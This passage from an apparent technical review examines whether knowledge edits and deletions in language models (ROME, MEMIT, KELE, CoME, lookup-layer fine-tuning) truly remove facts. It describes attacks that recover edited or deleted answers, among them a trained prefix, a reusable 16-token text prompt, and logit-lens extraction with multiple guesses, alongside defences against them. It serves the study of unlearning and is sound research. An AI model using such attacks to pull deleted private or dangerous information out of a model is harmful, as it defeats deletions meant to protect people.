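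Holmov and colleagues found that the edit had changed the removed positions less than the matrix in general. In GPT-2 XL, they measured a change of 1.85 at the removed positions and 18.47 over all positions. The mask therefore leaves most of the edit's change in the matrix. It removes weights mainly from a few output dimensions, including 74.6% of the weights for one of them.

They also compared other ways of choosing which weights to alter, and tried both zeroing the chosen weights and restoring their old values. When they chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, zeroing reversed far more edits than restoring. If zeroing worked only by undoing the edit, restoring the old values should have worked at least as well. Zeroing must also have weakened the new answer in some other way, perhaps by disrupting the layer's output. They don't report this comparison for the trained mask, where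 it would be most useful.

The mask's effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, varies. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In LLaMA-3.2, the edit raised it only from 9.46 to 9.59, and the mask raised it further, to 10.14.

In another pruning test, zeroing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most gave a reversal rate above 90%, as expected from the algebra, because this removes much of the edit directly. Pruning by column or by neuron activity reached 90% only after affecting 90% to 100% of the weights. If that result also holds when the weights are zeroed, the original answer can rank above the new one with almost none of the edited matrix left, so its support must come mostly from elsewhere in the network.

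Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a random mask of the same size. A random mask probably wouldn't reverse many edits, because removing a random tenth of the weights should remove about a tenth of the layer's output at Curie's key. In the worked example, that would leave radium with 3 points and krypton with 9. A useful control would be a second mask, with the same size limit, trained to make the model prefer a third answer, such as polonium, to krypton. If this mask worked equally well on unseen edits, the return of radium under the first mask would be much weaker evidence that the fact survived.

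### The case for over-attention

Holmov and colleagues think these edits have *over-attention* in common, meaning that later heads read heavily from the subject. They think this suppresses the original fact.

To separate attention and MLP contributions, they used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's output added to an answer's logit, averaged over 1,000 facts. They compared the new answer in the edited model with the original answer in the unedited one.

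In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention layers after it also contributed much more. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced a similar late rise, in layers 17 to 22 of LLaMA-3.2 and 25 to 35 of GPT-2 XL.

The mask eliminated these increases or shrank them considerably. In LLaMA-3.2, it also eliminated a rise in the MLP contributions of layers 20 to 22, which Holmov and colleagues take as a sign that attention had caused the rise. They conclude that successful edits work through over-attention.

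However, these measurements of what attention layers write do not show where the layers read, which is what over-attention is about. Suppose a head gives "Curie" 30% of its attention both before and after the edit. If the vector at "Curie" now favours krypton three times as strongly as it used to favour radium, the head will write three times as much for krypton as it did for radium, even though its attention to "Curie" has not changed.

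Wang and colleagues measured attention weights directly and found that edited models attend too much to the edited subject, but they treat this as a side effect that worsens answers about other facts. When they restrained the attention heads with the largest shifts during editing, the success of the edits fell by only 0.19%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that edits need over-attention, though over-attention in the unrestrained heads might have been enough for the edits to work.

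The disappearance of the late rise doesn't show that over-attention was the cause either. The mask changes an MLP matrix but no attention parameters. Once the edited layer writes less for krypton, later heads have less to pass on, so their contributions should fall whether or not they were attending too much. The mask is also trained to make the model's predictions resemble those of the unedited model, so the internal contributions should become more similar too.

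The test described earlier, which keeps the edited weights but gives later heads their pre-edit attention weights, would address this directly. Wang and colleagues made this swap in GPT-J for prompts about other facts, and it made correct answers more likely. For over-attention to explain a successful edit, the swap would also have to make "radium" more likely after "Marie Curie discovered".

### Making new edits with the mask in place

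In a final experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME edited the model. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They conclude that edits depend on the weights the mask removes, and that ROME can't easily make them through other weights.

The ROME formula suggests a simpler explanation. Because ROME's search for v* replaces the layer's output directly, a mask on the matrix doesn't limit it. But if ROME then calculates W′ without allowing for the mask, the layer actually computes

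(W′ ⊙ K)k*

where K is the mask and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. This usually differs from v* because part of the sum is missing. The edit may then fail simply because the layer never writes the value that ROME chose.

An editor who knew about the mask could still make the edit using only the weights the mask leaves. In GPT-2 XL, each number in the layer's output is a weighted sum of the key's 6,400 entries, and changing the weight on any one nonzero entry can give that sum any desired value. As long as the mask leaves one such weight for each output, the layer can still produce v* exactly, though the change might disturb other facts more than usual.

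The fall to 38% is still larger than expected from losing an arbitrary tenth of the weights, so the mask seems to remove positions that ROME's standard update relies on. This supports the claim that the edits share some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure is over-attention, and more than a third of the edits succeeded without those weights. Repeating the experiment with an update computed for the masked matrix would show whether the other edits failed because they needed those weights or because ROME's formula didn't account for the mask.

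## Recovering the original answer with a learned prompt

Reversing an edit means altering the weights, so the alteration itself may have supplied the answer. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the input. Their method, MEMENTO, trains a single prefix meant to bring back the original answer for any edited fact. If the prefix changes the model's answer about Marie Curie from "krypton" back to "radium", and she was not in the prefix's training data, the edited model may still hold the fact, or the prefix may have learned enough about typical answers to guess well.

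### What MEMENTO trains

MEMENTO puts the same 16 vectors in front of the token embeddings of every prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. The vectors don't have to correspond to any word. They contain 25,600 numbers in total for GPT2-XL, and 65,536 for each of GPT-J and Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Like any text before the subject, the prefix can change Curie's key and so lower the edit strength a(k). Attention heads at the last token can also read from the prefix, and their output there can make some answers more likely without involving the edited layers.

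Training minimises a sum of four losses. Below, ℓ(y) is the average log-probability per token that the edited model gives to the answer y after the prefix and the prompt.

- The recovery loss, L_rec = −ℓ(o), makes radium more likely.
- The preference loss, L_pref = −log σ(2ℓ(o) − 2ℓ(o*) − 0.5), rewards radium for leading krypton. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- The fluency loss, L_flu = KL(edited model, edited model with prefix), compares predictions on ten generic sentences, so that the prefix changes unrelated text as little as possible.
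- The distillation loss, L_dist = T² · KL(unedited model, edited model with prefix), compares predictions for the token after the factual prompt. The temperature T, set to 2, flattens both distributions so that less likely tokens count for more.

The total is L = L_rec + L_pref + 0.1 L_flu + L_dist.

Most of the recovery comes from the first loss term, L_rec. On MEMIT edits, Baser and colleagues recovered 79% of facts in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and 84% in Llama3 with all four losses, and 78.5%, 74.5% and 82% with L_rec alone. The distillation loss mainly limits the prefix's effect on how well the model predicts ordinary text. Without it, the prefix multiplied GPT2-XL's perplexity by 7.3, compared with 1.7 for the full objective. Distillation is the only term that uses the unedited model, and recovery fell only slightly without it. An auditor without the unedited model could therefore train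 a prefix, given the original answers to some of the edited facts.

### Recovery on held-out facts

Baser and colleagues followed the set-up that Holmov and colleagues used for their mask, with 1,000 CounterFact facts for training and another 1,000 for testing. The test is meaningful only if the test facts were edited too, since the model would otherwise give the original answers anyway. These facts were edited, with an efficacy of 85% to 97%. Holmov and colleagues edited the two sets as separate batches, and Baser and colleagues presumably did the same.

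The score is how often the model's top token matches the unedited model's. Each cell below lists the score for MEMENTO first and the mask second.

| Method | What it does to the MEMIT update | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Nothing | 79% / 79% | 80% / 72% | 84% / 62% |
| AlphaEdit | Restricts it to protect other knowledge | 80% / 78% | 82% / 71% | 85% / 78% |
| RECT | Keeps the 40% of entries with the largest relative change | 80% / 79% | 81% / 78% | 86% / 65% |
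| PRUNE | Compresses its largest singular values | 72% / 77% | 74% / 73% | 78% / 64% |
| CoME | Adds unlearning | 77% / 83% | 79% / 72% | 84% / 65% |

MEMENTO averages 80.07%, compared with about 73% for the mask. Its advantage comes from GPT-J and Llama3. On GPT2-XL, it does slightly worse than the mask on average, mostly because of PRUNE and CoME.

A prefix trained on one editing method also works on the others, with an average score of 78.5%. Some transfer is expected, because all five methods compute keys the same way and edit the same layers of each model. A prefix that moves Curie's key away from the edited one should therefore weaken all of these edits. ROME, or a method that edits other layers, would be a harder test.

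Baser and colleagues also made a text version by searching for a sequence of 16 ordinary tokens that works across many facts. It scored 49.0% on average, with little variation between models. Finding such a sequence requires access to a model's weights, but anyone who can send the model text can then use it.

These scores do not include the agreement without any prefix. Holmov and colleagues found that it was at most 14.4% for models edited with MEMIT, so the prefix must account for most of the matches, though failed edits could contribute a few. RECT on Llama3 has both the lowest efficacy, 85%, and the highest recovery, 86%.

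As with the reversal methods, the matching token may not be the original answer. For example, the fact counts as recovered if both models continue "Boeing KC-46 is a product of" with "the".

### What the prefix changes inside the model

For MEMIT edits, Baser and colleagues measured how much the edit adds at the subject's last token. This amount is the length of the vector ΔW k, where ΔW is the change to a layer's matrix and k is the key. The length is proportional to the size of a(k) for a single ROME edit, but only loosely related to it for a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits.

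The prefix reduced this length, summed over the edited layers, by 82% in GPT2-XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama3. The weights were the same with and without the prefix, so the whole reduction comes from the keys. If we use the remaining fractions, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.36, as the edit strength in the earlier worked example, all three are below the tie at 0.5, so radium would be the top answer each time.

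But reducing the edit's contribution wasn't enough to recover the original answer. The contribution fell about as much for the facts that MEMENTO failed to recover as for those it recovered. In some failures, the model may no longer have held the fact. The prefix itself may have caused others. The score compares the model with an unedited one, so a prefix that changes the answer for some other reason will cause a mismatch even when it cancels the edit completely.

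Logit lens results suggest that the prefix does more than cancel the edit. In the edited models, the original answer lost support in the later layers, especially in GPT-J and Llama3. With the prefix, it gained support at about the same depth as in the unedited models, and its final log-probability was higher than before the edit. Cancelling the edit should only return that log-probability to its earlier level.

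Baser and colleagues also compared the edited and unedited models' vectors at the last token of the prompt. In the final layer, their cosine similarity was 0.80 in GPT2-XL, 0.68 in GPT-J and 0.66 in Llama3. When both models received the prefix, it rose to about 0.99 in all three. This would be expected if the edit had almost stopped acting, but it could also happen if the prefix adds a large common component to every vector, making even unrelated prompts look alike. Comparing vectors for prompts about two different subjects in the same model, with the prefix before both, would show which is happening.

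Baser and colleagues say that none of this establishes a causal mechanism. Two interventions would help test for one. An auditor could leave out the prefix and scale the edit's contribution down to the level it has with the prefix. If the model then answers "radium" as often as it does with MEMENTO, weakening the edit is enough to recover the original answer. The auditor could also keep the prefix and restore the edit's contribution to full strength. If the model still answers "radium", the prefix must be supporting that answer in some other way.

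### Recall in models without an edit

In MEMENTO, Baser and colleagues also put the prefixes they had trained on edited models in front of prompts for the original, unedited models, and checked the answers against the facts. A language model judged whether each continuation expressed the correct answer anywhere, and a stricter rule required the continuation to begin with the reference answer. The scores with a prefix are averages over the five prefixes for each model.

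| Model | Judged correct, no prefix | Judged correct, prefix | Begins with the answer, no prefix | Begins with the answer, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.7% | 35.2% | 14.6% | 32.1% |
| GPT-J | 33.0% | 57.6% | 19.5% | 55.4% |
| Llama3 | 52.8% | 72.6% | 29.1% | 65.3% |
| Average | 35.8% | 55.1% | 21.1% | 50.9% |

The prefix has no edit to undo here, so it must improve the answers in some other way. It could do the same in an edited model, so part of the 80% may have little to do with what the edit left behind. This is less of a problem for the mask, because it lowered the judged score in 14 of 15 comparisons.

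These results are also hard to reconcile with the recovery scores. The prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of the unedited Llama3's continuations that began with the reference answer from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it must have changed the model's response to at least 42.7% of the prompts. When both have the prefix, the edited and unedited models are internally almost identical, so the edited model with the prefix should match the unedited model without it on little more than half of the prompts. The reported figure is 84%. Some answers could share a first token and then diverge, but probably not this many. The unedited model may also have received the prefix in the recovery test, although the description of the score doesn't mention it. The score would then measure how well the prefix cancels an edit, rather than how often it restores the model's old output.

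Part of the improvement comes from the form of the answers. Before training, a model may continue "Johannes Bugenhagen speaks" with "to the press after the meeting", which doesn't name a language. A prefix trained on a thousand short answers can make the model give a short answer. This would explain why the stricter score rose by about 30 points and the judged score by only 19. It may also explain some of the 19-point rise, since a continuation has to name a language to be correct.

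The prefix could also help the model recall facts that it holds but doesn't normally produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues show that such facts are common. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated two properties that an ordinary accuracy score combines:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the answer when given the original Wikipedia text up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. More than half of its gradable responses must be correct on at least one of these tasks.
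- A model *knows* a fact if it passes the same threshold on all of four questions without that text. Two ask for the object and two ask for the subject.

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they didn't encode. That difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps the models recall facts they already encode. Baser and colleagues cite this work and suggest that their prefix may do something similar.

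The comparison is weaker for the models they used. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts in their benchmark, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters and is much older. CounterFact may well be easier than that benchmark, but a small model probably still fails to encode many of its facts, and a prefix can improve the model's score on those only by helping it guess.

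### How a prefix can teach answers

Training a prompt on some facts and testing it on others doesn't rule out the possibility that the training taught the answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed this with BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words. For each relation, such as a person's native language, they trained a prompt made of a few vectors on 800 facts and tested it on facts about other subjects. Accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 31.1% for human-written prompts.

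They then repeated the training on a copy of BERT with random weights, which can't hold any facts. The trained vectors still produced some correct answers, mostly by learning the most common answer for each relation. For example, 60% of the native languages in the data are French, so always answering "French" is often correct. The subject's name can also help predict the answer. A simple classifier that saw only the training facts could learn that a subject with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and it answered 24.6% of the test questions correctly.

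To measure this effect, Zhong and colleagues called a test fact easy if the classifier, or a BERT model with random weights or embeddings, could predict it after training on other facts. The trained vectors outperformed the handwritten prompts by 34 points on easy facts and by almost 9 points on the rest. So the vectors did help BERT produce facts it had learned, but much of their apparent success came from patterns in the training data. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this kind of research, also treats it as an open question whether optimised prompts add knowledge to the model being tested.

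MEMENTO has as much opportunity as the mask to learn such patterns because it follows the same configuration. In the MEMIT data that Holmov and colleagues used, the two sets share ten relations and each have at most 174 different original answers. MEMENTO trains one prefix for all relations instead of one for each, but the prompt states the relation. The prefix could therefore still learn to favour chemical elements, or particular elements, after "discovered".

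The text version has much less room for this. Sixteen tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can carry at most 250 bits, enough to specify a common answer for each of ten relations but not to describe how names relate to answers. Its score is lower than the 80%, but may therefore be better evidence that the model itself supplied the answers. The text prompt could still lead the model to guess from a name, using associations learned in training.

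### Controls for teaching

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) has a good design for separating the two. Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that give few clues about one another, such as the years of different historical events. Retraining might improve any model's score on the test, so they divided the unlearned model's score by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for each of the three unlearning methods they tried.

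They also checked whether the retraining could teach the held-out facts. They invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Retraining changes the weights, so it reverses the edit rather than recovering the original answer, but the same comparisons would work for a prefix. The auditor would use the same facts to train one prefix on the edited model and another on the unedited model, then compare how often each model gives the correct answer. This would control for the general improvement in recall, but guessing needs separate controls.

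The most direct control is to include facts that the unedited model doesn't encode. The auditor could find these with the tasks from Calderon and colleagues, edit them in the same way as the others, and apply the prefix. Suppose the prefix recovers the original answer for 70% of the encoded facts and 15% of the rest. The 15% estimates how often the prefix succeeds by guessing, and it is probably a little too high because the tasks may miss some facts that the model does encode.

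As with the mask, testing on new relations and new answers would show how much the prefix depends on learned patterns. There is no such result for MEMENTO, so its 80% applies only to the kinds of facts it was trained on. An auditor could also use the split into easy and hard facts and report recovery on the hard ones separately.

A model trained without the fact would be the strongest control. The auditor would take two copies of a model, teach only one of them that an invented chemist discovered radium, and edit both to say "krypton". The auditor would then put the same prefix, trained on other facts, before the prompt to each copy. If only the copy that was taught the fact answers "radium", the answer came from that copy's weights.

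Teaching the invented fact by fine-tuning takes little compute, but it may not be a good stand-in for pretraining. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned their model on random birth years and then made it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods left less than 35% recoverable. A prefix that failed on fine-tuned facts might still work on facts learned in pretraining, such as Curie's discovery. Pretraining two small models, one on text with the discovery removed, would avoid this problem but take much more compute.

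The easiest control is an untrained prefix. MEMENTO starts from 16 copies of the embedding for "!", and typical prompts are only about nine tokens long, so even these meaningless vectors may change the subject's key enough to weaken the edit. A single trained vector recovered 54% to 58% of MEMIT edits, which suggests that weakening an edit may not take much. An untrained prefix contains no information about elements or anything else in the dataset, so training the prefix can't be the source of any original answers it recovers.

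## Editing so that less of the original fact remains

Most of the edits tested so far aimed only to make the model answer "krypton". Someone who wants to remove a phone number or a dangerous instruction needs the old answer to be gone, and doesn't need a new one.

### Counting any of several guesses

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and MEMIT to delete facts one at a time, by default making the model output the word "dummy" in place of the answer. They then measured how often an attacker could still get the answer within a limited number of guesses.

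The attacker runs some procedure on the edited model and collects a set of candidate answers, C. The size of this set, B, is the attack budget. The attack succeeds if the original answer is anywhere in the set, so for N deleted facts the score is

AttackSuccess@B = (number of facts whose original answer is in C) / N

Patil and colleagues allow an attacker several guesses because the attacker may be able to check each one, as with passwords, or act on all of them at once. A person who asks a developer to delete their address is also unlikely to be satisfied if an attacker can narrow it down to 20 candidates. By this standard, radium can count as recovered even when the model assigns it almost no probability in its output.

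They tried three attacks, each with a budget of 20:

- *Head projection* applies the logit lens at several layers and takes the most probable tokens from each. For GPT-J, it took four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21.
- *Probability delta* takes the tokens whose logit lens probability changes most from one layer to the next, since a deleted answer often rises in the middle layers and then falls.
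- *Input rephrasing* needs no access to the weights. It samples five answers to each of four paraphrases of the prompt.

On 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew before a ROME edit, the two attacks on the model's layers recovered the answer 37% and 38% of the time, and rephrasing recovered it 29% of the time. With a single guess, the probability delta attack recovered the answer for 18% of the facts.

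Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. If a prompt asks for someone's native language, 20 candidates could easily include the right one even if the model holds no information about that person. The main comparison has no baseline for lucky guesses. An auditor could run the same attack on a prompt about an invented chemist and count how often the candidates include "radium".

### Training the edit against the attacks

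Patil and colleagues then changed what the edit optimises. The table shows the results for ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact. The last column gives the accuracy lost on neighbouring facts, in percentage points.

| What the edit optimises | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing | Loss on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
| Make the original answer unlikely | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
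| Output a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 |
| Keep the original out of the top tokens at chosen layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 |
| Make the logit lens readings as uniform as possible | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| Make the original unlikely on paraphrases too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 |

The *max-entropy defence*, which makes the logit lens readings uniform, almost stopped both attacks on the layers. But rephrasing the prompt still recovered the fact 28% of the time, so the defence did little to prevent retrieval through other keys.

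This defence also trains the edit against the logit lens, which the attacks use too. The edit can therefore meet the training objective by changing radium into a form that the logit lens can't detect, without removing it. The results for GPT-2 XL give some reason to suspect this, because the defence lowered head projection's success rate to 6.3%, but probability delta still succeeded 41.4% of the time. The defence was also much weaker with MEMIT on GPT-J, where head projection recovered 34% of the answers.

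Training on paraphrases defended against the rephrasing attack only when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases. Stronger edits made the attack less successful but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

The row for a false answer is the closest to an ordinary edit, but its 99% may be weaker evidence for competition than it looks, because the original and false answers in CounterFact are usually of the same type. Training the model to output "krypton" may also raise other elements, including radium, in the middle layers. On zsRE, head projection recovered the original answer only 21% of the time after the same kind of edit. Checking how often the candidates also include thallium would show whether radium is there only because it is an element.

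### Penalising the original answer

ROME's search for the new value v* rewards krypton but has no term that penalizes radium. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for the original answer in *KELE* to improve multi-hop reasoning. They hypothesized, as does the preprint *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure* (2024), that an edit leaves some of the old fact behind and that this residue causes the model to give the original answers to multi-hop questions.

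To test this, they defined a *Retain Score* for the original answer on the direct prompt:

RS = (D(o) − μ) / σ

where D(o) is the final logit of the original answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary. A score of 5 puts radium five standard deviations above the average token.

In one study, researchers edited GPT-J with ROME and grouped MQuAKE questions by the total Retain Score of the edited facts in each question. On questions with higher totals, the model gave the original answer more often and the correct new answer less often.

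This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is only a correlation. A model probably has higher Retain Scores for facts it knew well, and those facts may also belong to questions it could already answer reliably. The total also tends to grow with the number of edited facts in a question, which could also affect how hard the question is. Comparing questions with the same number of edits and similar accuracy before editing would address both problems.

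The Retain Score is computed from the plain prompt, so it also measures how much support radium has while the edit is at full strength. Many scores were around 10 to 15 in unedited GPT-J and still between 5 and 10 after ROME. This favours competition over the other two accounts, but any chemical element probably scores well above the average token after "Marie Curie discovered", so it is more useful to measure how far radium scores above thallium.

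KELE finds v* by minimising

L = max(0, D(o) − D[k]) + L_new + λL_subject

where D[k] is the k-th highest logit. L_new rewards the new answer, and L_subject limits changes to how the model completes "Marie Curie is a", as in ROME. The rest of the edit follows ROME's formula.

The penalty stops once the original answer falls to place k. Zhang and colleagues used k = 3, so an edit can avoid the penalty while radium is still the model's third most likely answer, and Patil's attacker would then need only three guesses. By this formula, k = 1 would give no penalty, because no logit is higher than the highest. But Zhang and colleagues report a benefit at k = 1, so their code may count from zero, which would let the penalty stop one place lower.

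The next table gives their results on 3,000 MQuAKE cases, averaged over three styles of prompting.

| Model | Method | Original answer | Correct new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-J | KELE | 13.3% | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | Unedited | 48.4% | 7.7% |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | ROME | 37.3% | 14.0% |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | KELE | 27.4% | 19.0% |

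On GPT-J, KELE produced the original answer 5.1 points less often than ROME, but the correct answer only 1.8 points more often, so other answers must have made up most of the difference. The LLaMA-2 edits also left more than half of the original answers in place. One possible reason is that KELE edits layer 5 of LLaMA-2 and layer 7 of GPT-J, leaving deeper MLP layers unchanged. A different group, Zhang, Li and colleagues, suspected those deeper layers of supplying old facts in multi-hop questions.

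One example shows why these answers are hard to interpret. The edit gives the film director Satyajit Ray a Japanese son, and the question asks for the nationality of the child of the creator of Feluda, Ray's fictional detective. After ROME, GPT-J answers "India", which it could have guessed from Feluda alone. After KELE, it answers "Japan" and adds that Feluda is the most popular mystery novel in Japan. The second answer counts as correct, but the explanation doesn't suggest that the model reasoned through Ray's son.

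The penalty did little measurable harm beyond that done by ROME. On prompts about neighbouring facts, KELE scored 76.4% on GPT-J and 81.7% on LLaMA-2, compared with 76.0% and 81.9% for ROME. Zhang and colleagues warn that lowering an answer's score for one subject can also lower it for others. These prompts are a fair test of that because they have the same original answer as the edited fact.

### Subtracting the original answer

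Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, tried subtraction instead of a penalty. Their method works on top of MEMIT or PMET and has four steps:

1. Find the vector δ that makes the model answer "krypton" when added to the residual stream.
2. Find a second vector, δ′, in the same way, but with "radium" as the target.
3. Estimate the part that δ′ shares with δ, and call it δ″. They assume that this part carries general language ability and should stay.
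4. Subtract the rest of δ′ from the edit's target.

If z is the target vector for the original method, the new target is

z′ = z − α(δ′ − δ″)

where α sets the strength of the subtraction. To limit side effects, they change only the 20% of entries where δ′ − δ″ is largest.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, adding CoME to MEMIT raised the paraphrase score from 88.6% to 91.1% and lowered specificity from 73.7% to 73.2%. Adding it to PMET on LLaMA-3 raised the paraphrase score from 79.2% to 83.6% and lowered specificity from 75.3% to 73.3%. So CoME makes edits somewhat more general, but the edits also disturb neighbouring facts slightly more.

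Jung and colleagues describe CoME as removing outdated knowledge, but their evidence is the usual output scores, which can't show that the original answer, radium, is gone from the model. The prefix that Baser and colleagues trained is a more direct test, and it undid CoME edits about as often as plain MEMIT edits.

The way CoME finds δ′ may help explain this. It searches for a change that would make "radium" more likely, but the unedited model may already give that answer a probability close to 1. That would leave little to improve, so δ′ could be small or have little to do with how the model normally produces "radium". Even an accurate δ′ would affect only what the edit writes for Curie's key.

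### What remains after a change of value

KELE, CoME and the defences that Patil and colleagues tested all change the value that the edited layers write for the subject. They leave the attention heads, the token embeddings and the unedited MLP layers unchanged. The new value can counter support for radium from those components, but only while the edit is strong.

The earlier worked example makes this concrete. There, the new value gave radium 0 points and krypton 10, while the other components gave radium 3. Suppose that a method with a penalty finds a value that gives radium −6 instead. The totals are now

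radium = 4(1 − a) − 6a + 3 = 7 − 10a

krypton = 10a

At full strength, radium's total is −3, down from 3, so a test on the plain prompt would find almost no support for it. The tie moves from an edit strength of 0.5 to 0.35, so the edit can be weakened more than before without losing its lead, but at a = 0.2 radium still leads by 5 to 2. In the prefix experiment's models, the amount written by MEMIT edits fell to between 0.13 and 0.36 of its normal level, mostly below even the new tie.

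KELE and the ROME-based defences still use ROME's rank-one update, which includes whatever counters radium. If deleting the strongest singular term reverses such an edit, it should therefore remove both the support for krypton and the suppression of radium. The reversal and recovery experiments described earlier included CoME but not KELE or these defences, so they don't test this prediction.

### Editing the layers that look up the fact

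In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which weights to edit. They divide recall into two steps, much as Geva and colleagues did. They call the early MLP step *fact lookup* and the later step *extraction*, and they include late MLPs as well as attention heads in extraction. If an edit changes only extraction, the fact is still in the residual stream, and the model may retrieve it by another route when asked a different question. They therefore trained only the lookup MLPs.

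To find these layers, they used data on 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors. Probe accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated these as the lookup layers. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so for that dataset they first found the components that directly affected the answer's logit and then looked for MLPs that acted through those components.

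The edits were made by fine-tuning, with extra losses to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction. In one CounterFact experiment, the lookup layers contained about 1.1 billion weights. An edit of this size can change several of the MLP layers that hold a fact, whereas ROME changes one matrix.

For comparison, they trained all the weights, all the MLPs, or components chosen by their effect on the output. They measured that effect with causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching. The table covers models made to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns of results give the share of prompts that still led to "basketball". MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam used to check for damage to other abilities.

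| Weights trained | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |

Edits guided by causal tracing and attribution patching left the fact easy to reach in another format. Training the lookup layers prevented this and did not visibly lower MMLU scores compared with the alternatives. But each multiple-choice question had four options, so a model that had lost the fact should choose basketball, the right answer, about 25% of the time. A score of 11% suggests that the model learned to avoid the right answer. Training all the MLPs gave the score closest to 25%.

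The poor results for causal tracing don't directly apply to ROME. Guo and colleagues trained the attention and MLP components with the largest effects in causal tracing, which in Gemma-7B included later MLP layers. ROME edits an earlier MLP layer to change its output at the subject's last token, so it may already affect how the model looks up the fact.

Their analysis of which weights an edit changes is also less clear-cut than their conclusion. In a separate experiment, they unlearned facts by setting about 6 million weights to zero. When they used causal tracing to choose the components, this removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 0.13% in the lookup MLPs, so the edits favored extraction only slightly.

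### Relearning and probing

A model that still holds the original fact could score low on new prompts because the fact is hard to retrieve. Guo and colleagues therefore used the retraining test from Deeb and Roger. They edited models to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained each model on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half.

Accuracy on the untrained half rose to as much as 63% with causal tracing, but reached only about 20% with the lookup layers. The lower figure is again below chance, which is one in three for three sports, so the retrained model was probably still giving the false sports for many athletes. The test shows that the edit was hard to undo, but it can't show whether the true sport was still stored.

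The advantage is also smaller over simpler methods, since training all the weights, all the MLPs or a random selection gave competitive results on the same test. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the original answers with any method, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the test was too weak for those facts. The test retrains the model on half of 16 or 64 facts, which is very little data, and learning one CounterFact answer gives the model little information about the others.

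Guo and colleagues used probes to examine what the edits changed. They trained the probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the athletes whose sports they had edited. After edits based on causal tracing, probes in the early layers still found the true sport almost every time. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes found the true sport least often and found the false sport earlier in the network. But on Gemma-2-9B, training all the MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as editing the lookup layers.

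These probes are better evidence than a test of the output because they are applied to the vectors from which later heads would extract the answer. But a probe trained on normal athletes detects a sport only when it is represented the same way as for those athletes. The true sport could remain in a form that the probe misses, or in the weights of later attention heads. Guo and colleagues found attention heads after layer 2 that affected the representation of the sport, but they trained only MLPs. One proposed remedy is to edit attention and MLP weights together.

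It would be informative to test this method with the learned prefix next. Fine-tuning spreads changes over many keys and layers, so changing the subject's key might weaken the edit less than it weakens a MEMIT edit. Baser and colleagues' experiments didn't cover edits to lookup layers. Deleting strong singular terms might also have less effect here, because fine-tuning doesn't have to put its whole change in one direction.

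### Editing the embeddings

The methods so far either leave the token embeddings unchanged or train them along with all the other weights, without targeting them specifically. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) introduces EMBER, which edits the embeddings precisely and works alongside existing methods for erasing knowledge from MLP layers. It targets a whole concept rather than a single fact. Adding EMBER to those methods improved erasure and made the knowledge harder to relearn.

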